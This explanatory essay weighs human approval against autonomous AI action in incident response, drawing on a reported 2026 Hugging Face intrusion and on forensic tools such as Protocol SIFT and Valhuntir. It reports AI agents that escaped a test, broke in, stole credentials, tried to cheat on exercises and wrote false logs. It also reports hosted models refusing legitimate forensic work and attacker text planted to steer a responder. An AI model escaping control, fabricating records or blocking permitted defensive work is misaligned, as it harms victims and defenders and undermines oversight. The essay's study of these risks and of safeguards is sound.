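# How far an AI incident responder should act without a human: speed of analysis, authority over evidence, and publication

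## What an incident response involves, shown by the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Incident response is the work an organisation does when someone has broken into its computers, or may have. Practitioners usually divide it into stages. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, such as a login from an odd place or a program that contacts an unfamiliar address. Triage means deciding which alerts deserve attention, since most turn out to be harmless. Analysis means working out what the intruder did and how far the damage goes. Containment means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Eradication means removing whatever the intruder left behind, and recovery means putting systems back into service once they can be trusted. Notification means informing regulators, customers, the police or sometimes the public. The stages seldom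 happen in strict order. A team may have to disconnect a machine before it understands the attack, and may later learn that it disconnected the wrong one.

Larger organisations give this work to a security operations centre, a team that monitors logs and measurements from the organisation's systems (its telemetry), often around the clock. Software has long done part of this monitoring. Large language models can now also read the logs, explain unfamiliar code and, once someone connects them to the right tools, disable an account or send a message to a regulator. An *AI responder* is an AI system that investigates a security incident and may also act on it. People in the field disagree about how much it should do without a human decision. The answer probably depends on the task, because wiping the wrong server is a very different mistake from misreading a log.

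Hugging Face, whose widely used platform hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion in July 2026 that involved AI in both the attack and the response. The company then published an unusually full account of its response. Nearly all the evidence about that response comes from the company, which affects how reliable some of the claims below are.

### The attack, and who noticed it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test. The agents got in through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials (the keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are), and moved on to other internal systems.

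Hugging Face published a second post, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July with a technical timeline. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company sorted about 17,600 recovered attacker actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, spanning 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The accompanying replay page gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. Some of that activity took place on an outside machine that the agent used as a base. Hugging Face puts the time inside its own infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, according to a longer extract reproduced by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

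About two thirds of the actions fell on a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm, lists 3,779 actions on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the agents went from running code in one container to having administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours. Most of the actions failed, and a human attacker would have given up on many of them or at least stopped to sleep.

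Hugging Face used AI from the start of its defense. A language model sorted its security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and the correlation of those signals flagged the compromise. It is less clear what happened between the flag and the first human reaction. Two accounts agree that the alert was not escalated enough, but they disagree about correlation. According to noze, several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but nothing joined them into one picture and nobody raised the alert's severity as they should have. *Every credential was a read*, a post by the security vendor Delinea, says the system correlated the attack correctly and then failed to escalate it.

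The dates also suggest late detection. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure, published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and noze reports that the last recorded action, on Monday afternoon, came after the security team had cut network access. If both are exact, Hugging Face noticed the intruder late in the campaign, after Saturday's burst was over. Hugging Face lists among its repairs a change to its alerting, so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". It has not published how long the signal waited in July, but the change suggests that paging did not work as it should have that weekend.

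### Reading 17,000 events

Once the team knew it had an intruder, it used analysis agents built on language models to find out what the intruder had done. The agents analyzed the full log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the order of events, identified which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker's presence, such as a file hash or a network address, that other defenders can search for.

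The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, compiled a post-mortem of the intrusion with Hugging Face and several hundred security chiefs. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the post-mortem lists several signs that the intruder was an AI: it repeated steps that had already succeeded, mixed brilliant moves with pointless commands, and left behind thousands of lines of invented log text. An analyst, whether human or model, who takes every line of such a log at face value will report events that never happened.

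The team began with hosted frontier models, which commercial providers run on their own machines and rent out over the network. To reconstruct the attack, the team had to submit real commands, working exploit code and traces of the channel through which the intruder controlled its programs. The providers' safety guardrails blocked these requests because, Hugging Face writes, they cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware.

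The refusals affected Hugging Face's forensic work, after the language model that did the triage had already raised the signal. Hugging Face does not claim that they delayed containment, and it gives no count of blocked requests or estimate of the time it lost. This evidence does not support Help Net Security's conclusion that effective defence would have been impossible without switching away from the guarded commercial models. Others do report similar refusals. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*) that he keeps an older model for security work because the newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis.

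Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run on their own machines before they need it. Providers can also verify who their customers are and give vetted defenders access to stronger models, as OpenAI does through a programme that Hugging Face joined after the incident. But vetting a customer takes time, and a company has little of it during an intrusion.

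Hugging Face says running the model locally had a second advantage, which was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's environment. That was true of the GLM-5.2 analysis, but it can hardly have been true of the earlier attempts, since a request has to reach the provider before the provider's guardrail can block it.

The intruder had split up, encrypted and compressed much of its traffic, and the team used GLM-5.2 to decode most of it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25 per cent of the stolen secrets, and reproducing the intruder's encryption key revealed four times as many. Responders use the list of exposed credentials to decide what to cancel, so a team that had acted quickly on the plain search alone would have cancelled a quarter of the stolen credentials and left the intruder the rest.

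### Throwing the intruder out

The company closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised nodes (the individual machines in a group), revoked the affected credentials and, as a precaution, began replacing secrets more widely. The revocations have limited outside confirmation. Willison recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

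The intruder had scattered code from security exercises across the infrastructure, and the defenders could not always tell it from rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence deep inside a machine. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reports on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, says that the team rebuilt the system wherever there was any doubt, and that in many cases tearing down whole clusters of machines was the safest way to contain the attack. Somebody had to judge that an unnecessary rebuild would do less harm than a rootkit left in place, and faster analysis would not have removed the need for that judgement.

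Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three things that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline, and immutable infrastructure, meaning machines that a team replaces from a clean template instead of repairing in place. Immutable infrastructure deserves more attention in arguments about AI because it partly determines how freely a responder, human or AI, may act. Tearing down a machine by mistake does little harm if a template can restore it within minutes, but the same mistake is serious if someone configured the machine by hand over five years.

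Hugging Face notified users in a statement on 16 July, three days after the intruder's last recorded action. The company told them what it knew, recommended that they replace their access tokens, and promised to contact affected parties directly. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. It had not finished assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data, and it did not know which model had attacked it.

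Later statements corrected earlier ones, as usually happens. According to an early wording of the 27 July timeline, preserved by skybrian, five datasets held solutions to the exercises the agent was trying to cheat on. In the wording that Schneier quotes, the names and files of those datasets only suggest a connection. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem describes three partial datasets and a final day of intense activity, which fits poorly with a day-by-day count that peaks on the Saturday. None of these differences is serious, but they show that even a well-documented incident, with people checking the work, remains unsettled two weeks on.

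### "Hours" instead of days

The most widely repeated claim from this case is Hugging Face's statement that its analysis agents let it do "in hours what would usually take days" and match the adversary's speed. Other defenders may well plan around this claim, so the evidence for it matters.

No team of human analysts worked through the same log with ordinary tools while someone timed them and counted their mistakes, so the comparison does not rest on a measurement. "Usually" refers to the company's experience of other incidents, and few of those can have looked like this one. The ratio also depends on what one assumes, as a rough calculation shows. If a person spends one minute on each of the 6,280 clusters, the reading takes about 105 hours, which is thirteen working days for one analyst and fewer than three for a team of five. At one minute for each single action, the total rises to about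 293 hours. So "days" is believable for a decent-sized team, but may be too low an estimate for a small one. Both totals assume that somebody has already grouped the actions and decoded the payloads, which is where software saves the most labour.

Hugging Face also has not said whether the hours include the failed start with hosted models or the time people spent checking what the agents produced. On 16 July the assessment of customer data was still under way, and the detailed timeline appeared two weeks after the intruder's last action. The agents probably produced a working reconstruction in those hours, good enough to act on, but the finished investigation took longer. The company has not published an error rate for the agents' findings, and a fast reconstruction with wrong entries can waste more time than it saves.

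Matching the adversary's speed, or *parity of speed*, means that the defender's analysis keeps pace with the attacker's actions. The agents at Hugging Face worked over the full log of the attack, which exists only when the attack is over or nearly so. Part of that log came from the outside machine, and the team retrieved it while already removing the intruder. The company showed that AI can work through the record of a four-and-a-half-day attack in much less time than the attack took. It did not show that AI can keep up with an intruder on a Saturday night, while the intruder is still collecting keys. Only the triage could have shown this, and the alert went astray at that stage.

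In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the security of such agents, Siddik (2026) labels Hugging Face's reported reconstruction of the intrusion in hours "preliminary", his term for statements by the organisations involved that nobody has independently corroborated. He adds that the label describes the status of the evidence and that he is not judging the claim's plausibility. After the timeline appeared, noze also listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing. OpenAI has since published a technical report confirming that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the report covers OpenAI's own environment and response, so it offers little evidence of how quickly Hugging Face analysed its logs.

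The claim could still be true. Hugging Face called reconstruction by hand "impractical" at this volume, which is easy to believe. AI seems to have let the team read far more than it could have unaided, but "hours instead of days" does not seem a reliable basis for calculating how much faster the work went.

### What the company has not told

In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits AI with the detection and the analysis. It uses "we" for everything else, including revoking, rebuilding and deploying. That "we" could mean an engineer, a manager who approved a plan, or a script written months before. Hugging Face does not name anyone who approved the separate steps or describe how approval worked, which is the largest gap for deciding how far an AI responder should act alone. People can therefore cite the case with some justification to support fast AI analysis, but it provides almost no evidence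 for or against letting AI carry out the containment.

The intruder had taken over a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face and used it as a base for the whole campaign. During what Hugging Face calls its "counter-intervention", the team retrieved some of the agent's logs from that computer, and the published reconstruction relies on them. The computer's owner was a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its post to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised and that the customer had left an unsecured endpoint open to the public.

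At least three parties had an interest in that evidence: the victim who wanted it, the customer whose machine held it, and the provider who ran the hardware. The summary of the timeline leaves out how the responders got the logs. If the customer or Modal handed them over, the matter is simple. If the responders took the logs from the machine themselves, they entered a stranger's computer and, despite having better motives than the intruder, may also have lacked permission. Most people would want a person to have made that choice, preferably after talking to a lawyer.

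A threat-intelligence team outside Hugging Face also gathered such material. *Dead drops in public*, the team's sponsored article in SC Media, describes how its monitoring found two public repositories where the agent had stored its working files. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including files stolen in the breach with their contents largely intact. Because the repositories were public, the team could download the files without entering a private machine. But an automated collector that copies whatever an intruder leaves in public will also end up holding the victim's data.

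The order of the notifications is also unknown. The company said on 16 July that it had reported the incident to law enforcement, but at the end of July it was still unclear whether it had contacted the FBI, or when.

### Reading, deciding and acting

Arguments about AI in incident response often treat autonomy as a single quantity. A widely used older scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did the same, ranking automation in ten levels from a human who does everything to a machine that does everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead considers the level of automation separately for each function of a system, as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It also notes that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

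The model by Parasuraman and colleagues has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the expected effects on human performance guide the choice of level. A system can therefore be fully automatic in analysis and fully manual in action without being incomplete or inconsistent.

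For a stolen key, acquiring information means collecting the logs in which the key appears. Analysing it means concluding that the intruder has read the key and working out which services would accept it. Selecting a decision means choosing between several defensible options: revoke the key now and break whatever depends on it, set up a replacement first, or leave it live for an hour and watch where the intruder goes. Carrying out the decision means sending the command. An AI responder needs access to the logs to acquire and analyse information at full speed, but it doesn't need authority to make the decision or carry it out.

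*Authority* here means both the permission to carry out an action and the technical power to do so. An AI responder that has an administrator's password but is instructed not to use it has the power without the permission, and the instruction is the only safeguard. A limit is firmer when it is built into the *harness*, the code around a model that fixes which tools it can use and checks what it reports. If the harness has no tool for revoking keys, the model cannot revoke one, even if its analysis favors doing so.

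The separation has a limit, and most of the later disagreement comes from it. How long the intruder can use the key depends on all four functions. If the analysis takes two minutes but the person who must decide takes six hours to answer the phone, the fast analysis gains little. One proposed remedy is *parity of autonomy*, in which the defender's system acts with as little human decision as the attacker's does. Another is better paging, the one Hugging Face reports having adopted.

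A responder needs authority for *state-changing actions*, which alter a system, an account, a piece of evidence or what outsiders know, but not for reading and analysing. Ten acts from the Hugging Face case fall into the following categories, where "containment" here includes cleanup.

| Act | Kind | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts with a language model | Analysis | Nothing directly |
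| Rebuilding the timeline from the action log | Analysis | Nothing directly |
| Decoding payloads and listing exposed credentials | Analysis | Nothing directly |
| Cutting network access | Containment | Connections, including any that honest users need |
| Revoking and replacing credentials | Containment | Every person and program that relied on the old ones |
| Rebuilding compromised machines | Containment | The machines, and any traces still on them |
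| Sending attack logs to a hosted model | Evidence handling | Who holds the material |
| Retrieving logs from the outside machine | Evidence handling | Who holds the material, and perhaps the machine |
| Reporting to law enforcement | Publication | What the authorities know |
| Posting the disclosure of 16 July | Publication | What everyone knows |

Retrieving logs from somebody else's machine and sending logs to a hosted model both move sensitive material across an organisation's boundary, and neither is easy to undo. Yet the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues put both on the harmless side, because the first is a way of acquiring information and the second is a step in analysing it. The functions classify an act by its part in the work, while the need for authority depends on the act's effects. An AI responder that is free to "investigate" could therefore do either of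 these things without anyone having thought of them as actions.

People may also have to prove later how evidence was handled. A *chain of custody* is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what was done to it. Rebuilding a machine may destroy evidence, so a single command can help contain an intrusion and also erase evidence of it. *Publication* means any statement about an incident that leaves the organisation, whether it goes to regulators, victims, other defenders or the public. It includes private reports, such as one to the police.

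A person can oversee an AI responder's state-changing actions in several ways. With a *human in the loop*, the system proposes an action and waits at an *approval gate* until a person agrees. If the responder had found the stolen key on that Saturday evening and nobody had answered its request, the key would have stayed valid. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse the action. The responder would then have revoked the key immediately. However, this arrangement provides no human oversight if nobody is watching, and some actions, such as emailing every customer, can't be reversed.

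*Pre-authorisation* is permission, given before an incident, for a defined class of actions under stated conditions. For example, a company might decide in June that its system may revoke any credential that appears in an intruder's traffic, at any hour, except those that payments depend on. If a credential covered by this rule appears in July, the system revokes it without waiting for approval. A person has still made the decision, but for a class of cases and without having seen this one.

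Whoever wrote the rule in June therefore needed to foresee the kinds of error it permits. The most familiar is *wrongful containment*, the containment of a machine, account or person that was not part of an attack. This mistake would have been easy to make at Hugging Face, because the intruder used genuine credentials and left behind exercise code that resembled rootkits. A simple rule such as "isolate any machine with a suspected rootkit" would have taken down machines that had none. The defenders did much the same thing on purpose, having decided that they could accept the consequences.

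## The case for fast analysis with human decisions

One position on AI in incident response is that an AI responder should read and analyse as fast as the hardware allows, while a person decides on every state-changing action. People who hold this view want defenders to match attackers' speed but not their autonomy. They think this is possible because most of the time lost in an incident goes into finding out what happened, and comparatively little into deciding what to do about it.

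### Where the time goes

Rob T. Lee built the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic tools, in 2007 and is now chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff. His *Introducing Protocol SIFT* describes an analyst at 3:14 in the morning, two hours into a breach investigation, who has just lost 20 minutes to an error message. The analyst has a memory dump, a copy of a computer's working memory, but the program that reads it needs a profile for the right version of Windows, and the analyst cannot remember the profile's name.

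The work that follows is mostly routine. The analyst lists the running programs in two different ways and scrolls through both lists looking for differences. The analyst then runs three more tools on any suspicious program to check its network connections, look for injected code and extract a copy for study. Each step requires exact syntax, and someone has to carry the result to the next tool. Lee calls this "expensive human RAM". He says that with AI running the tools, a loop that used to take 90 minutes takes 12, including the analyst's review.

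rud.is' *[un]prompted Spring 2026 Threat Hunting in the Matrix* (2026) also identifies the analyst as the bottleneck, trying to remember everything while switching between eight browser tabs. That post is about threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has flagged, which is usually less urgent than incident response. Lemon (2026) writes in *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* that there is routinely more data than a person can process in a reasonable time.

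All three are experienced practitioners who build or teach AI tools for this work, so they may be inclined to see the bottleneck where their tools help. Lee's 90 and 12 minutes are his own figures for a task he describes, and he does not present them as the result of a timed trial. The Hugging Face case supports the premise only in part. Reading 17,000 events was slow work of the kind Lee describes, but time was also lost before any investigation began because nobody escalated the alert.

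### Why a person should decide

One reason to leave decisions to humans is the risk of wrongful containment. If an AI responder disables a payroll clerk's account because she logged in from a hotel, it does nothing to stop an intruder, and several hundred employees may be paid late. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on software identities and credentials, warns that AI can quarantine the wrong systems or block legitimate users based on an inaccurate account of events. Logs may be incomplete, and a burst of legitimate activity can look hostile. NHIMG's unsigned guidance gives no actual cases, so it offers little evidence for the warning.

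NHIMG wants human approval for quarantining a machine, disabling an account, replacing keys, closing a ticket and destroying evidence. It would allow some autonomous action where the risk is low and the action is reversible, so it does not fully support requiring a person behind every state-changing action.

The intruder also writes some of the evidence the model reads. File names, log messages, email subjects and comments in scripts can all contain instructions aimed at the model. AppliedIR's *Security Model*, the security documentation for a forensic platform described below, treats human review as the main protection against this. A manipulated model that can only write reports gives the attacker a false entry that a person may catch, but one that can disable accounts may let the attacker choose which ones.

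The remaining argument for human decisions is that a defender has to explain its mistakes to the customer whose service it cut off, and perhaps to a regulator or a judge. Lee jokes that "the AI told me there was malware" would make a poor defence in court. The attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion suffered very little from its many failed actions. On this view, the attacker can act without a human decision partly because it doesn't care who gets hurt, and a defender has no reason to copy that.

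### Protocol SIFT

Lee's own system, Protocol SIFT, runs Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, inside the SIFT Workstation. The agent can use more than 200 forensic tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets a model find and run outside software. An analyst can ask it in ordinary language to find hidden processes in a memory image, for example, and the model chooses which tools to run and in what order.

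According to the SANS Institute, the analytical output comes only from deterministic tools, which always give the same result for the same input. The investigator validates and interprets that output and writes the report. This is meant to stop the model from inventing evidence. Lee allows Claude to run a program that extracts readable text from a file and then interpret the result. He prohibits it from summarising the raw bytes, because it could falsely report evidence of a well-known hacking group in someone's family photographs. The system logs the model version, prompt, tool and raw tool output at each step so that a person can retrace the work.

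In Lee's example, Claude runs two tools on a memory image. One reads the operating system's list of processes, and the other searches the memory for traces of any process. Process 2500 appears only in the second tool's results. An intruder may have hidden it, but a program that recently ended can leave the same trace. Claude therefore checks for network connections and finds an active one to an outside address. It also finds injected code and saves a copy of the process. The analyst compares the report with the raw output and decides whether the process is malicious.

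The model does a lot of interpretation here, whatever the official division of labour. It picked out the discrepancy that mattered and chose what to check next, so the analyst is reviewing the model's interpretation. The model can also misread correct tool output. In *find-evil*, an account of his entry in a SANS competition, Vobbili says that Protocol SIFT invents indicators of compromise because it skims tool outputs of 50,000 lines. The SANS Institute (2026) concedes in a press release that the system hallucinates more than its team would like.

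The same release describes the demonstration that made Protocol SIFT well known. At the RSA Conference, a large security event, Lee typed "find evil" and had a forensic analysis of a computer's C drive 14 minutes and 27 seconds later. Responders had told him that such work can take a week or longer. Other SANS Institute accounts of the demonstration use different baselines. Publicity for a talk by Lee gives three days, while *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* gives an analyst's day. Counting eight-hour days and a five-day week, the speed-up is about 166-fold, 100-fold or 33-fold, depending on the baseline, and even the lowest figure would be impressive.

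The 14-minute analysis was a single run on one machine, though. It used a system that Lee had built over a weekend and that SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) calls an early prototype. Conference Intel's *SIFT* (2026), an unsigned summary of a talk Lee gave about the system, reports 100 per cent accuracy and says that Lee had compromised the machine himself. If that is correct, he knew what there was to find. Someone has to know the answer to score a test, but an intrusion staged by the tester may be much tidier than a real one. The 14 minutes also exclude the time a person then needs to validate the findings.

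The audience seems to have seen the difficulty. SANS recalls that nobody doubted the agent could run the tools, and that people doubted whether a responder could act on its report during a live incident. Human validation is one answer to that doubt. (SANS also set up a competition, Find Evil!, to test such agents.)

Lee has also tried Protocol SIFT with more than 40 students in several SANS classes. Two thirds showed what he calls meaningful improvement in how quickly they reached findings, and one third struggled. This evidence is informal, since he does not define "meaningful", give the times or describe a comparison group, and he was assessing his own system. He says the students who struggled had spent ten years or more learning particular commands, and found it harder to put into words what they were looking for than to type. If he is right, some of the people best qualified to check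 the model's work may be among the slowest to benefit from it.

### One finding in Valhuntir, from draft to signature

The SANS Institute's advanced incident response course uses Valhuntir, a platform from the AppliedIR project with a more formal approval process. The model gathers evidence and drafts findings, and a human examiner approves or rejects them. AppliedIR's *User Guide* warns that if you just tell the system to "Find Evil", it will more than likely hallucinate. Lee typed those same words into a different system on stage, so the warning is a good reason for caution about the demonstration.

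In the guide's example, a tool called AmcacheParser shows that Mimikatz, a program for stealing passwords, appeared on a Windows machine at 14:32 UTC. Prefetch, a Windows record of programs that have run, has no matching entry. So Mimikatz was apparently on the machine, but there is no sign in Prefetch that anyone ran it.

Before the analysis, the examiner registers the evidence file or asks the model to do so. The platform computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The examiner can then lock the evidence folder, which makes it read-only. The model may also check hashes, but a person must confirm at the terminal before the folder is locked or unlocked. According to AppliedIR's *CLI Reference*, the AI cannot call the command-line program that handles the lock.

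The model runs AmcacheParser, and the platform records the call under its own reference number. The model is then supposed to show the examiner the record itself, not a summary, and get an informal go-ahead in conversation. Next, it files the finding with the reference number, a level of confidence, and separate fields for what the evidence shows and what it might mean. The platform looks up the number in its logs and automatically rejects the finding if there is no trace of the tool call and the model has supplied no supporting commands.

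The Mimikatz finding is now a draft. A review page in the browser shows the examiner how the claim traces back to the tool's output and the original file. The examiner can correct the wording, for instance if the model has written that the intruder "used" Mimikatz, and then approve or reject the finding. The examiner enters a password to make the decision final.

According to AppliedIR's security documentation, the model cannot give approval itself. It has no tool for doing so, and the command-line program reads the password directly from the terminal, where the model cannot enter text. The browser version proves that the examiner knows the password without sending it anywhere. The documentation calls the platform AIIR, apparently an older name, so these details may have changed.

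When an examiner approves a finding, the platform cryptographically signs its observation and interpretation with a key derived from the examiner's password. It stores the signature outside the case folder, where the sandboxed model cannot reach it. If someone later changes "was present" to "ran" in the finding, the text no longer matches the signature. The final report includes only approved findings, and the platform checks them against the stored signatures when it generates the report.

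The signature is good evidence that someone with the password approved this exact text, but it doesn't show whether they looked at the AmcacheParser record first or whether approvers notice errors. AppliedIR describes nine layers of protection, of which only the signatures offer a cryptographic guarantee. It also warns that a model with terminal access from another computer could use the examiner's login to run commands outside the platform's controls. The model still could not approve a finding without the password.

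Protocol SIFT and Valhuntir both have a person decide whether a claim becomes a finding. In the work their makers describe, neither system disconnects machines or disables accounts on a live network. A similar password check could guard a command that does, but the person would face a different decision, because an examiner can confirm that Mimikatz was on a server without knowing what will stop working if that server goes offline.

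### The queue at the approval step

The main objection is that this design only moves the delay to the wait for a human decision. Suppose a breach investigation takes Lee's 90 minutes and reaching someone with the authority to act takes another hour, for a total of 150 minutes. Cutting the analysis to 12 minutes reduces the total to 72, so the response is only about twice as fast even though the analysis is seven and a half times as fast.

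Faster analysis can also make the wait for a human decision longer. If an AI responder proposes an action every two minutes and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviewer will clear only 12 of the 30 requests that arrive in an hour. The last of the remaining 18 will wait about an hour and a half. Lee acknowledges that he does not know what will happen when such a system moves from the classroom to a company with 500 analysts, or how to keep the work forensically sound when the verification loop runs faster than people can follow.

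Defenders of human approval reply that a well-prepared decision can take less than five minutes. The AI responder can put the proposed action, the evidence and the likely side effects on one screen. If the review takes 30 seconds, one person can clear 120 requests an hour, and the queue in the example never forms. Valhuntir's review page already works roughly like this for findings. It displays the chain of evidence beside each claim, lets the examiner approve or reject with a single key, and requires the password to commit the decisions.

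Related actions can also go into one bundle. Hugging Face's response consisted of a few kinds of action, and a person could approve the revocation of 200 credentials together, for example. Bundling is probably the stronger part of the reply, because it reduces both the number of decisions and the time each one takes.

An organisation can also keep somebody on call. If a queue forms because everyone is asleep, more staffing can fix it without giving software more authority. This is expensive for a small organisation, because a week has 168 hours and keeping one person awake and at work around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Paging someone at home is cheaper, but approvals then depend on someone like Lee's exhausted analyst at 3:14 in the morning.

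Bundling leaves a harder problem, because the approver sees only the evidence the model selects and will not see a log entry it missed. Lee tells analysts to compare the AI's summary with the raw output, but doing that properly will often take minutes. An analyst who decides in seconds is mostly trusting the model. It is therefore hard to have both approval quick enough to answer the objection and the careful validation that was the reason for involving a person.

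Some attacks may be too fast even for a good approver. The SANS Institute says an adversary can now go from first entry to full control of a Windows network's accounts in eight minutes. Lee's improved loop takes 12 minutes, so such an attacker could finish before the analyst had anything to approve. Lee himself writes that the adversary's loop still runs in seconds and that defenders have "just stopped losing quite as badly".

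## The case for letting the system act on its own

An attacker who needs eight minutes can finish before anyone has found the person who must approve the response. Some people conclude that responses to the fastest attacks should not need approval. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, makes this argument using the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making with four steps (observe, orient, decide and act). AI can cut the time needed for the first two steps to almost nothing, but it cannot shorten the time a person takes to decide, so the whole cycle runs at human speed however good the analysis becomes. The author says an attacker who lets a machine take all four steps would move orders of magnitude faster than a defender who waits for a person to decide.

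The author also argues that a reviewer who repeats the AI's work before approving it uses up much of the time the AI saved, while one who doesn't adds little protection. The author concedes that reviewers still catch real errors but thinks those errors are becoming rarer.

The author argues for letting AI act on its own only in a specific class of decisions in contested environments, where a capable adversary's speed may determine the outcome. For most decisions the author wants a person in charge, and considers the current arrangement, in which AI recommends and a person decides, fine for routine security work.

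Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, is more forceful and urges defenders to take AI "off the leash". He is chief executive of Sevii, which has a commercial interest in the autonomous defence he recommends. He wants software to investigate every alert, look for the same intruder on other machines and repair the damage in minutes. But he would automate repairs only on low-risk machines, and the security team would have to approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. Neither author proposes giving AI the same autonomy in every case.

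### How fast intruders spread

The most relevant measurement is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. It calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes of the first access. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), an article on CrowdStrike's August findings, describes attackers who took over an account and were removing data less than five minutes later.

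CrowdStrike draws these figures from its own threat hunters and analysts. Its announcement gives neither the number of intrusions nor a median, so it is hard to tell whether 29 minutes is typical. The average leaves out intruders who never reached a second system, since they have no breakout time. CrowdStrike also sells fast defences, so it has a commercial interest in attacks seeming fast. But the argument would still hold if the figure were fairly far off, since an hour's wait for approval would be too long even at the slower 2024 speed.

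The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Often one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection. The second group then has access almost at once but can wait days before using it, so a person may have longer than 22 seconds to decide. Mandiant advises defenders to clean up the first infection before an attacker starts working by hand inside the network. That is a good reason to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, and perhaps to let software deal with them.

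Mandiant's other findings suggest that approval is often not the main delay. Median dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before discovery, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage cases it was 122 days. In 48 per cent of investigations, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider or from the attacker. Removing an hour-long approval step doesn't help an organisation that hasn't noticed the intruder. Aubley writes, without giving a source, that attackers have an average head start of 241 days. A delay that long would also be mostly a failure of detection. His proposal to investigate every alert might improve detection, but it requires only faster analysis, which people who want humans to make the decisions already accept.

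### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The Cipher Brief essay relies mainly on a different measurement, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. Its figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Tom's Hardware (2026) attributes to Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. According to the essay, the mean time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The website projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

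Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* explains the calculation. The site takes flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue and keeps those with confirmed attacks, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total. For each one, it counts the days from publication in the US national vulnerability database to the earliest recorded sign of exploitation. It groups the flaws by the year in their CVE number, and drops the most extreme values before taking the mean. In May 2026 the results included these:

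| Year in CVE number | Flaws | Median days | Mean days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

In this table, the 2026 mean was between a day and a week. It was also bound to be low, because the site last checked its numbers on 11 May. By that date, attackers had had only 130 days to exploit even a flaw published on 1 January, compared with eight years for a flaw from 2018. The average therefore leaves out 2026 flaws that attackers will first exploit later, such as in 2028.

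The early values are probably too high as well. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, notes that almost nobody kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018 and that CVE records don't contain the true date of disclosure. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources. For 2024, the Clock listed 320 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before or on the day of disclosure), while VulnDB listed 89. Jericho suspects that the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but admits that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw records.

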